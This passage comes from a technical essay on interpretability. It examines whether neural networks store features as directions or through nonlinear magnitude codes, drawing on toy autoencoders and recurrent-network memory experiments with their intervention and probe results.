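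The answer also depends on the choice of features. Suppose we use only 30 features, one per token, and each feature's value is the total scale at which its token appears. In the sequence "b, d, d", the value for d is 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. If the token vectors are at right angles to each other, these 30 values are both linearly represented and linearly accessible. The nonlinear step is working out from 0.56 that d was in the second and third positions.

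Quantised packing can be redescribed as linear in the same way. If the features are y and the rounded version of x, then t is a weighted sum of the two, and rounding is the only nonlinear step in computing it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such codes can be seen as linear with "more exotic features". They don't expect nonlinear compression to be a fundamental obstacle to interpretability, because researchers could reverse-engineer it like any other computation in the network. They would expect more difficulty if a network did complex computation without decompressing first, but they think this is unlikely.

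### Does crowding favour nonlinear codes?

One can also argue that crowding should push networks towards linear codes, because nonlinear storage is fragile under interference. In a nonlinear code, the effect of turning a feature on depends on what is already there.

For example, if a network reads a feature by squaring the activation along some direction, turning on a feature of size 1 raises the reading by 1 when there is no interference. If interference has already contributed 0.3 to the activation, turning on the feature raises the reading by 1.6, from 0.09 to 1.69. If the interference is −0.3, the increase is only 0.4. A dot product would rise by 1 in all three cases.

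The magnitude code is fragile for a related reason. It makes some features very small. One unrelated feature of size 1 in a random direction in 64 dimensions typically changes a dot product with a token vector by about 0.125, nearly twice the scale of the fourth token, 0.064. Even in 10,000 dimensions the typical change is 0.01, more than the scale of the seventh token. Quantised packing with Z = 10 has the same problem, because a shift of 0.125 in t is more than one step.

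A linear code is noisier to begin with, but the same extra feature degrades it far less. If a network stores nine tokens in 64 dimensions, with a random unit vector for each token-position pair, the other eight tokens cause typical interference of about 0.35. One more active feature raises this to about 0.38.

Nonlinear codes can be useful even when many things share the space. The magnitude code can hold nine tokens in the same few directions because the interference among them is orderly. Each token is much weaker than the one before, and the model subtracts the right token at each step. But the code can't easily tolerate interference from features outside the sequence.

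A shortage of dimensions makes a compact code more useful, but it also tends to increase the interference that such a code can't tolerate. A network could protect the sequence by keeping all its other features at right angles to the token vectors, but that would use up some of the dimensions that the compact code saves. The most favourable case for a compact code is a narrow network that has to store one sequence and almost nothing else, such as the small recurrent networks that learned a magnitude code.

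The fragility argument is still a conjecture. It assumes without proof that linear codes are the most robust way to store many features at once, though this seems plausible. It also assumes that the network reads the fragile features while the interference is still present. If earlier steps could identify and subtract the unrelated features, a magnitude code might survive in a more crowded network.

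## What trained toy models do when features outnumber dimensions

The hand-built codes show that a small network could compress features nonlinearly, but not that it would learn to do so in training. Researchers have trained many small networks with more features than dimensions, and these networks leave features out, merge them or give them overlapping directions. However, almost all of them encode features with a single matrix, so they could not have learned a nonlinear encoding.

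### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Elhage and colleagues used a very simple one:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values and h is the activation vector, which has fewer entries than x. Each column of W is one feature's direction. To reconstruct the features, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

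Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of decreasing importance, with two dimensions to store them in. When the features were never zero, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored only four, in two "antipodal pairs" whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

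The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference, but a pentagon also has positive interference. Turning one feature on gives readings of −0.81 for the two features furthest from it and 0.31 for its two neighbours. A negative bias can reduce the positive readings, but one large enough to cancel them completely would also erase any feature with a value below 0.31. The trained networks had a slight negative bias, which left some error.

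Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each nonzero with probability p. If it drops one feature and always guesses that feature's average, the squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, the squared error is p²/3, as in the earlier comparison with quantised packing. Storing both therefore gives a lower error when p is below 4/7.

If one feature is less important than the other, the features must be sparser for overlap to be the better solution. At p = 0.5, overlap is better only if the less important feature has at least two thirds of the other's importance. At p = 0.1, it needs only 6 percent. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between these solutions.

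Features can also merge. If two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the network may store their sum and discard their difference.

Even these simple arrangements were hard to learn in two dimensions. Gradient descent often got stuck in a worse one, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the best result. This somewhat supports their doubt that training would find a more complicated nonlinear code.

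### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature receives. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

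| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Readings of the other features when one is on | Capacity of each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate directions | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 or −0.81 | 2/5 |

A model has limited capacity to divide among its features. At the minimum of the loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount when the feature's capacity is already 1, and it gets nothing if more capacity would reduce the loss by less than that amount even when its capacity is 0. Features can share dimensions when each increase in capacity helps less than the last, but if each increase helps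 more, the best solution gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a different network, which computes a weighted sum of squared features. In that network, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3. Features that are spread evenly around zero when on meet this condition if they are on less than 60 percent of the time.

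Scherlis and colleagues also trained Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder on six features, varying the importance of one. With five dimensions, that feature got its own dimension once it was important enough. With three, it could still share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. Scherlis and colleagues' own network behaved much the same with three dimensions as with five.

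The difference in the autoencoder probably comes from how many dimensions are left for the other five features. If the important feature has one of five dimensions to itself, the others have four and need only one antipodal pair. If it has one of three to itself, the others have two, so the network must drop one of them or let them interfere even when only one is on. Pairing one of them with the important feature avoids this and causes errors only when both features in a pair are on. More features per dimension therefore lead to more sharing, but the network still represents each feature as a direction.

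*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) includes a control in which the autoencoder had as many dimensions as features. In that case, every feature got its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74 percent of features shared dimensions at a sparsity of 30 percent, meaning each feature was zero 30 percent of the time. With four or eight times as many features as dimensions, sharing began only at a sparsity of about 60 percent, so more crowding did not make sharing begin at a lower sparsity.

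In the most extreme case, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and each feature zero 99 percent of the time, every feature had a capacity of only about 0.08, below the usual cutoff of 0.1 for treating a feature as dropped. Yet every feature's vector was longer than 1 on average, and the reconstruction error was low. A feature that the network still represents can have low capacity because it shares dimensions with many others.

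### When a network stores every feature

With thousands of features, whether a network drops features or overlaps them depends more regularly on its width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks stored more features, and wide enough networks stored them all. At every width tested, the network stored more features than it had dimensions.

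Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing the error from dropping a feature, which doesn't depend on width, with the error from storing it. The storage error comes from interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with width. For m features with k active on average, the two errors are equal at a width of order k log(m/k), provided that k is large but much smaller than m. For 50 active features out of 10,000, k log(m/k) is about 265, though the actual threshold also includes a constant that depends on the feature values.

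Sparse optimisation needs a width of the same form. This autoencoder manages with a much simpler readout because it only minimises average error.

Well below the critical width, the loss is proportional to the number of active features and hardly changes with width. Well above it, the loss is inversely proportional to width. Guo and colleagues' formulas give an error at a width of 1,000 of about 13 percent of what it would be if the network stored nothing. If some features occur more often than others, the network stores the rare ones last. It also needs more width to store every feature than it would if all were equally common, but its loss is lower.

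A better decoder of the same type would not help much. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) analyses a version of the autoencoder with separate encoding and decoding matrices and so many features that the interference on each one behaves like random noise. In one trained network with 512 features, each on 4.5 percent of the time, the decoder multiplied each feature's value by about 1.29 and subtracted 0.18. This filters out weak interference but also erases values below about 0.14.

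Cowsik and colleagues argue that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each reading separately would improve the loss by at most a constant factor. The input completely determines the interference, but a decoder that processes each reading alone cannot determine what to remove. This limit doesn't apply to a decoder that subtracts features one at a time.

### Narrow layers without sparse or independent features

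Making a network narrower does not always cause superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed networks that they had trained on algorithmic tasks and found that the number of effective features did not exceed the number of neurons. They think this was probably because the inputs were not sparse. However, they counted features with sparse autoencoders, which might miss items that differ only in magnitude.

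Correlations between features can also change how they are arranged. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), narrow ReLU autoencoders arranged correlated features in a circle, much as a purely linear autoencoder would. Wider ones placed features in antipodal pairs, and when there were nearly as many dimensions as inputs, each feature got its own direction. The encoder was a single matrix at every width, so a change in geometry with width is not by itself evidence of a switch between nonlinear and linear encoding.

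### Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons

The autoencoders only store and recover features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network that must also compute the ReLU of each of its 100 input features, using only 50 hidden neurons. Each feature is nonzero 2 percent of the time, with a value between −1 and 1, so two are active on average. The hidden neurons have ReLUs and no biases, and a single matrix turns their activations into the 100 outputs.

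An earlier version of this network appeared to compute in superposition, but its advantage came from a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore removed it.

A network trained on squared error computed half of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all of them about equally well. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so ignoring a feature adds more to the loss. The solution that ignores half the features did about 28 times worse on this loss. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also led the network to spread its error evenly.

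All these runs had the same width, number of features and sparsity, so capacity pressure alone did not determine whether the network dropped features or overlapped them. In Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder, squared error was enough to produce overlap. One likely reason is that its ReLU comes after the decoding matrix and can remove interference from the output. In these runs the ReLU comes before the decoding matrix, so nothing removes interference from the matrix's output.

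In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the others.

The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix (the pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing it). Replacing the trained output matrix with such a scaled pseudoinverse increased the loss by only 15 percent. The network also makes all its outputs somewhat too small, which reduces interference on inactive features.

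To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's codeword neurons, for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The largest output was always for the feature whose neurons received the activations, so the positions of the activations, not their magnitudes, determined which feature the network decoded.

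They also built simplified networks with only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons and a scale for the output matrix. The loss was 13 percent higher than the original network's when they used that network's codewords and 12 percent higher when they used codewords they had designed for low overlap, so the exact choice of neurons matters little.

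Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the codewords binary because each neuron is either in the codeword or not. But the activations still grow in proportion to the feature's value, so a codeword is a direction with five to seven large coordinates. Borobia and colleagues likewise describe the decoder as a linear readout.

The network had little room to compress features nonlinearly. Without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation, so a single positive feature can only move the activation vector along a straight line. This rules out quantised packing, which needs activations to change in steps.

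If two features used the same neurons at different scales, the network could not distinguish them, because a feature with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.4 would produce the same activations as a feature with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 1. The ReLU makes the encoding slightly nonlinear, because a negative feature can switch off neurons that it shares with a positive one, but this is far too little to pack several values into one number. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a network with a more flexible encoder would use codewords too.

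### Linear encoders settle the question in advance

The same objection applies more strongly to the autoencoders. Their encoder is h = Wx, so they represent features as directions at every width, whatever training does to W. They show which linear code training finds, but not whether training would still produce a linear code if the encoder could also learn nonlinear ones.

The decoder also limits what these autoencoders learn. W could produce an idealised magnitude code, such as h = f₁ + 0.4f₂ for two binary features. But a dot product with a bias and a ReLU can't recover f₂ from h, because f₂ is off at h = 0, on at 0.4, off at 1 and on at 1.4. There is therefore no reason to expect training to produce this code in these autoencoders.

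These restrictions are standard in the field. Guo and colleagues state that their work rests entirely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) replaces the ReLU with a power function but keeps the linear encoder. In their survey, Shi and colleagues define the encoder as linear and classify theoretical results by decoder type. A short literature search found no autoencoder study that used a nonlinear encoder, varied its width or depth, and compared the resulting codes. The recurrent networks that stored tokens by magnitude have a nonlinear encoder, but they are not autoencoders of this kind.

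The toy models still help us judge how strong the pressure is, because a nonlinear code could remove at most the error that a linear code leaves. This error can be small when features are sparse and the layer is wide enough to store them all, so a nonlinear code would gain little. The potential gain is larger when features are dense, or when the layer is so narrow that the network drops many of them.

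A small experiment could test a nonlinear encoder. An autoencoder with several ReLU neurons on each side of a one-dimensional bottleneck would be trained to compress two independent numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. On this task, the hand-built quantised code beats linear codes even with realistic ramps. If training regularly reached a similar error and the encoder learned similar steps, that would show that gradient descent can find a nonlinear code. Repeating the experiment with a two-dimensional bottleneck would test whether the network stops using that code once each number can have its own direction.

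## The experiment in which small recurrent networks stored tokens by magnitude

Unlike the toy autoencoders, recurrent networks can learn a nonlinear code, because they build their activation vectors over several nonlinear steps. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks of six widths on the same memory task, then edited the activation vectors to find out how the networks stored the tokens.

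### How a gated network writes to memory

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which keep a single activation vector called the hidden state. When a GRU reads token number t, it updates its hidden state h like this:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here uₜ is new content, which the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state. The update gate zₜ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, or channel, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. A value of 1 overwrites the channel, a value of 0 leaves it unchanged, and anything in between mixes old and new content.

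The gates alone can produce a magnitude code, which is simplest to show when uₜ depends only on the current token. If every gate stays at 0.5, each update halves the channel's existing value, so three tokens end up at scales of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, with the latest token strongest. If the gates close gradually, from 1 to 0.29 to 0.10, the three tokens end up at about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The first token is then the strongest and each later one is roughly 0.4 times the one before, as in the hand-built model.

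Gates can also produce separate subspaces. A channel whose gate goes 1, 1, 0 holds only the second token, because the second token overwrote the first and the closed gate blocked the third. If the gates of different channels close at different times, the channels hold different tokens. For a GRU, the two codes therefore differ mainly in how the gates close.

### The repeat task

In the repeat task, the network reads a sequence of random tokens, then a special token that marks the end of the input, and has to reproduce the sequence from the beginning. The sequence has one to nine tokens, with the length chosen at random, and each token is one of 30 that can repeat. While reproducing the sequence, the network receives each token it produces as its next input. It uses the same weights for reading and repeating, and the hidden state at the end of the input has to hold all the information it needs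 to reproduce the sequence.

Csordás and colleagues trained each network on one million sequences and tested it on 5,000 others. There are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens, so the networks could not succeed by memorising the training data. They trained five networks at each width from 48 to 1,024. On average, the networks of width 48 repeated 95 percent of test sequences without a mistake, and those of width 64 repeated 97 percent. At widths of 128 and above, the average rounded to 100 percent.

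The researchers tested three hypotheses about how the networks stored the tokens. They edited the hidden state at the end of the input and let the unchanged network repeat the sequence from there. An edit succeeded only if every output token was as intended. Each hypothesis led to a different kind of edit, and the last three columns of the table give the success rate of each kind.

| Width | Token-position features per dimension | Task accuracy | Separate positions | Adjacent pairs | Magnitude |
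| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 5.6 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 4.2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

### A subspace for each position

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own subspace. If so, one could transplant the tokens in some positions from one hidden state to another. For example, replacing the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 in the hidden state for "f, d, k, c" with those from the hidden state for "b, m, a, e" should make the network output "b, d, a, c".

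The subspaces may not line up with individual channels, so the edit uses a trained rotation of the hidden state and a trained table that assigns each rotated dimension to one position or to none. The table lets positions have subspaces of different sizes. The first position might well have a larger subspace than the ninth, since every sequence has a first position but only the longest have a ninth.

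The edit worked at widths of 512 and 1,024, which is good evidence that those networks store positions separately. Its failure in narrow networks is harder to interpret. Each rotated dimension can belong to only one position, so the edit would also fail under ordinary superposition, where every token-position pair has its own direction and the directions overlap. Superposition is the main linear alternative to a magnitude code, but it is an unlikely explanation because linear probes, which can tolerate some overlap, also failed on the narrow networks.

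This edit was also more demanding because it changed about half the positions at once, while the other two each changed a single token. This makes partial success look worse in this column, but it can't explain the zeros.

### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

Csordás and colleagues next hypothesized that the networks store adjacent tokens as pairs. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input. For "b, d, a", it would store the pairs (b, d) and (d, a). After producing d, it would find the pair that starts with d and output the other member, a. The scheme fails when tokens repeat, because in "b, d, b, a" either d or a could follow b. The networks handled repeated tokens correctly, so the researchers concluded that the networks must have some additional mechanism.

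Changing one token means replacing the two pairs that contain it. This edit worked 97 percent of the time at width 256 and about half the time at 128, but almost never at 64 or 48. It always worked at 512 and above, but this adds no new information because any network with a separate subspace for each position would also pass.

The edit's success at width 256 doesn't establish that the network stores each pair as a unit. The edit would work equally well if some dimensions held a mixture of two neighbouring positions, because the transplanted state has the right tokens in both. Such mixtures could arise if the gates closed a little less sharply than in the widest networks. The networks of intermediate width would then be using the separate-position code, with some overlap between neighbouring positions.

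### Shared directions at different scales

Neither hypothesis explained how the narrowest networks did the task. In a network of width 64, all the update gates closed together and gradually as the sequence went on, whereas in a network of width 1,024, the gates of individual channels closed sharply at different positions, in the same way for every input. This difference led Csordás and colleagues to suspect that the narrow networks used scale to mark position.

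To test this, they replaced one token at a time by subtracting its vector and adding another token's vector at the scale for that position:

s = gγʲ + βj + b

h′ = h + s ⊙ (x̂ − x)

Here j is the position, x is the vector for the old token and x̂ is the vector for the new one. The token vectors are learned for this edit and are the same at every position. The scale s is the sum of an exponential term, gγʲ, a linear term, βj, and a constant, b. The parameters g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each channel. In the hand-built model with a ratio of 0.4, changing the third token from a to c would mean adding 0.16(c − a).

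The magnitude edit succeeded 83 percent of the time at width 48 and 87 percent at width 64. Not all of the failures came from the edit, because the unedited networks already got 5 percent of sequences wrong at width 48 and 3 percent at width 64. At width 64, the magnitude edit has 2,176 adjustable parameters, fewer than the separate-position edit's 2,656 (2,016 for the rotation and 640 for the assignment table), so extra parameters don't explain its success.

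As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale in every channel rose by 1 per position. Accuracy fell to 21 percent. The relationship between scale and position therefore has to be learned for the edit to work well. The control doesn't show that this relationship is exponential, because it also fixes the linear part.

### Why the magnitude edit works on wide networks too

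The magnitude edit worked even better on the wide networks, succeeding 91 to 95 percent of the time at widths of 256 and above. This is surprising if those networks keep each position in a separate subspace.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can imitate the wide networks' gates. All the networks start with open gates and close them as they read, and the edit can give each channel its own rate of decay. If a channel's scale is 1 at position 1 and almost zero afterwards, the channel effectively responds only to position 1. The formula cannot make a single channel respond only to position 5, for example, but many channels with different curves can approximate this together.

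So the edit isn't specific to magnitude codes. When channels have different scale curves, changing position changes the direction of the added vector as well as its length. The high scores in the last column therefore aren't enough to show that any network stores tokens by magnitude. The argument that the narrow networks do so also depends on the gates and on the failure of the other edits and the linear probes.

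The result also doesn't show whether wide networks avoid scaling. The separate-position edit shows that they have a linear code with independent positions, but they could also write each later token more weakly within its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues describe the wide networks' representations as "compatible with onion-based mechanisms". A stricter edit could use one scale per position, shared by all channels. It should still work on a network that closes all its gates together but fail on one that gives each position its own channels.

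### Does counting directions explain the switch?

According to Csordás and colleagues, the narrow networks use a magnitude code because it needs only 30 directions, whereas token-position pairs would need 270. Their results fit this count rather well, since treating positions as separate mostly fails at width 256 and mostly works at 512. However, they trained no networks between these widths, so the change could come anywhere in that range.

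The count gives each token its own dimension within each position, which is more than necessary. Five dimensions can distinguish 32 tokens if each token has a different pattern of plus and minus ones. A token's dot product with its own pattern is 5, and with any other pattern it is at most 3, so picking the largest dot product always gives the right token. Nine positions would take 45 dimensions, so the networks of width 48 and 64 could both in principle hold all nine positions in separate subspaces.

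A less organised linear code needs more dimensions. Suppose that each token-position pair has a random direction and that the network reads a position by choosing the token with the largest dot product. By a rough calculation, it would misread about a quarter of the tokens in a nine-token sequence at width 64, fewer than one in 500 at width 256, and practically none at 512. The narrow networks therefore have too few dimensions for a random linear code but enough for the best one, so the capacity pressure on them depends on which linear codes training can find.

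Besides storing tokens, the hidden state also has to track how far the network has got in repeating the sequence. The output layer applies the same weights at every step, so a network with separate subspaces has to move each token in turn to where the output layer can read it. With a magnitude code, the next token is always the strongest one left, so the output layer can read it directly. The narrow networks may have benefited from this simpler readout as much as from the saving in storage.

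The adjacent pairs are also hard to reconcile with the direction count. If the networks of width 128 and 256 really store pairs, their code has more features than the 270-feature code they supposedly have no room for. There are 900 possible token pairs for each of the eight pairs of adjacent positions, or 7,200 in all. Writing each token pair as the sum of a vector for its first member and another for its second would reduce this to 480, which is still more than 270. The count fits the results better if the networks of intermediate width only mix neighbouring positions.

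The experiment varied capacity pressure only through width, since all the networks used the same 30 symbols and the same range of sequence lengths. But going from width 64 to 1,024 adds more than storage, because it also multiplies the number of weights in the matrices that update the hidden state by 256, from about 25,000 to 6.3 million.

### An LSTM that also rotates its tokens

The closest follow-up is *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), which analyses an existing long short-term memory network (LSTM) of width 128 that repeats English words one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. An LSTM is a gated recurrent network that carries two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, from step to step. This one had learned the 30,000 most frequent words, which use 42 phonemes.

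They measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state as it read a word. The changes became smaller at later positions, as they would in a magnitude code. Three untrained networks of the same design showed no such decline, so the pattern came from training. But the direction of the change caused by a given phoneme also depended on the phoneme's position. The directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones, whereas in a pure magnitude code they would be the same at every position.

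Momeni and colleagues then edited single phonemes. They compared the earlier edits with a new one in which the scale can only shrink with position and the added vector rotates. Each pair of channels rotates by an angle proportional to the position, at a speed learned for that pair. The table gives the success rates for edits that turn real words into non-words and for the reverse.

| Edit | Real word to non-word | Non-word to real word |
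| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate positions | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Adjacent pairs | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Learned scale, as in the GRU experiment | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Shrinking scale with rotation | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Each of these edits changes a single phoneme, so changing several positions at once can't explain the poor result for separate positions. The rotating edit's advantage came mostly from position 4 onwards, where shrinking scales become hard to tell apart. The rotating edit also has slightly fewer parameters than the original formula, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its better performance.

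The failures are partly due to the network's training on English words. When Momeni and colleagues excluded non-words containing three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words, the success rate of the rotating edit rose from 0.72 to 0.87. When they changed one real word into another, both scale-based edits worked more than 99 percent of the time. The evidence for rotation therefore comes mainly from sequences unlike those the network had learned to produce.

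They also tried a scale that changes linearly with position, with no exponential part. It did as well as the full formula from the GRU experiment, at 0.66 against 0.65, so the formula's success in this network is not evidence that scales shrink exponentially. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the GRUs.

The two codes could be ends of a continuum, differing in how much a token's direction rotates between positions. With no rotation, the direction is the same at every position, as in a magnitude code, while enough rotation makes the directions at different positions perpendicular, as they would be with separate subspaces. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether rotation increases with capacity. They studied a network of only one width, so they can't tell whether it does, but a gradual increase would fit the blurred positions that the GRUs of intermediate width may have.

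### Other architectures

Nobody seems to have replicated the width comparison, with GRUs or any other architecture. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) also study pressure on capacity in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*. They treat the need to remember as an additional source of pressure and study how that need affects the arrangement of features in recurrent networks, but they don't repeat the experiment.

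Recurrent networks don't store everything by magnitude. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports interventions on GRUs and LSTMs trained to match quantities. Those networks kept their number variables in identifiable subspaces, although the values varied along a continuum and were not fully discrete. Tracking a quantity takes much less memory than storing nine tokens in order, so this result is compatible with the capacity argument but doesn't test it.

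Csordás and colleagues suspected that magnitude codes would also benefit LSTMs, and the results for English words partly support this. They thought such codes could also emerge in transformers and state space models, but tested neither. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mistakenly cites their experiment as covering "reduced-scale LLMs" as well as recurrent networks, but they trained only GRUs. Lee and colleagues likewise list the onion code only for GRUs in their survey of linear and nonlinear representations.

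Transformers have less need for this code because they can attend to earlier tokens instead of packing a whole sequence into one vector. State space models, like GRUs, must carry the past forward in a state of fixed size, so they are a more natural place to look for magnitude codes in networks people use in practice.

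## Whether width or the method of readout explains the result

The networks that stored tokens by magnitude were narrow, but they also received each token they produced as their next input. Either condition might explain the magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues report a control in their appendices that helps separate the two. They trained GRUs of the same six widths on the same task without feedback. While repeating a sequence, these networks received only a meaningless padding token at each step.

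### The same networks without feedback

Removing feedback leaves the width, the number of tokens and the number of positions unchanged, so if a shortage of dimensions forced the narrow networks to use a magnitude code, they should still need one. The table gives Csordás and colleagues' results without feedback for the same three kinds of edit.

| Width | Task accuracy | Separate positions | Adjacent pairs | Magnitude |
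| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

At width 64, the networks without feedback repeated nearly every test sequence correctly, and those with feedback repeated 97 percent correctly. The pair edit, which swaps linear subspaces, worked 95 percent of the time. A linear code therefore fits in 64 dimensions, so lack of room did not force the magnitude code at that width.

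The results at widths 128 and 256 support the same conclusion. Without feedback, the edit for separate positions always worked at width 128 and above. With feedback, it worked 1 percent of the time at width 128 and 18 percent at 256, and became reliable only at 512. If room alone determined when a network gives each position its own subspace, feedback would not change the width at which this happens. These results are therefore hard to reconcile with the fourth premise of the capacity argument, that networks use separate directions whenever they fit.

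The control also helps interpret the earlier edits. The magnitude edit succeeded 87 percent of the time on networks of width 64 with feedback but 41 percent without it, so its success on narrow networks is not guaranteed. On wide networks it works with or without feedback.

A network without feedback never receives the token it would need to look up a stored pair, yet at width 64 the pair edit still worked far better than the single-position edit. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these networks store pairs. A simpler explanation is that neighbouring positions share some dimensions, which may also be true in the networks of intermediate width with feedback.

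### What different probes can read

Csordás and colleagues also froze the trained networks and fitted new decoders to the hidden state at the end of the input. The linear probe and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network, output the whole sequence at once. Two other probes were GRU decoders, one with feedback and one without. The last probe repeatedly identified a token and subtracted its learned vector, scaled for the token's position, from the hidden state.

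Each cell gives the share of sequences the probe decoded without error, first for networks trained with feedback, then for networks trained without it.

| Probe | Width 48 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.01 / 0.89 | 0.31 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| MLP | 0.02 / 0.53 | 0.04 / 0.95 | 0.55 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.10 / 0.77 | 0.25 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
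| GRU with feedback | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Subtracting | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

At width 64, the linear probe read 89 percent of sequences from networks trained without feedback and 1 percent from those trained with it. Both kinds of network had 64 numbers for storing the same sequences.

A linear probe that scores 1 percent may still recover part of a sequence. The million training sequences cover nearly all possible sequences of up to three tokens, and the test set excludes every training sequence, so almost every test sequence must have at least four tokens. A probe that read the first three tokens perfectly and guessed the rest would score close to zero. In an idealised magnitude code, a linear probe can read the first token.

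The MLP did little better than the linear probe on the narrow networks with feedback, so a nonlinear decoder is not enough if it has to read the whole sequence at once. Csordás and colleagues go further and say that such a code cannot be decoded without feedback. That seems too strong, because the GRU decoder without feedback still read a quarter of the sequences at width 64. A recurrent decoder can in principle compute from its own state which token it just produced, and subtract it. Feedback makes this much easier by supplying the token directly.

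The subtracting probe read 96 percent of sequences from the width-64 networks without feedback, but a linear probe also worked well on them. The subtracting probe's success alone therefore can't show that a network uses a magnitude code, and the failure of the one-shot probes is more informative.

### The evidence for pressure at width 48

The networks with feedback did better than those without it only at width 48, where they repeated 95 percent of sequences against 88 percent. Csordás and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of distinguishing so many directions in 48 dimensions. This is the experiment's best evidence that capacity pressure matters, because a magnitude code worked well at a width where the networks without feedback failed more often.

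This evidence is weak, though, because the two ranges overlap. The standard deviation was 0.11 across the five networks without feedback, compared with 0.01 across those with feedback. Four networks at 0.935 and one at 0.66 would give the same average and standard deviation as the networks without feedback, and that pattern would suggest one bad training run more than a limit on storage.

Part of the shortfall also seems to come from readout rather than storage. Csordás and colleagues trained a new GRU decoder with feedback on the frozen states of these networks, and it recovered 92 percent of the sequences, more than the networks had repeated. The states therefore held information that the original decoders did not use. None of the three edits worked well on these networks, so it is unclear how they stored that information.

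### How wide a random linear code must be

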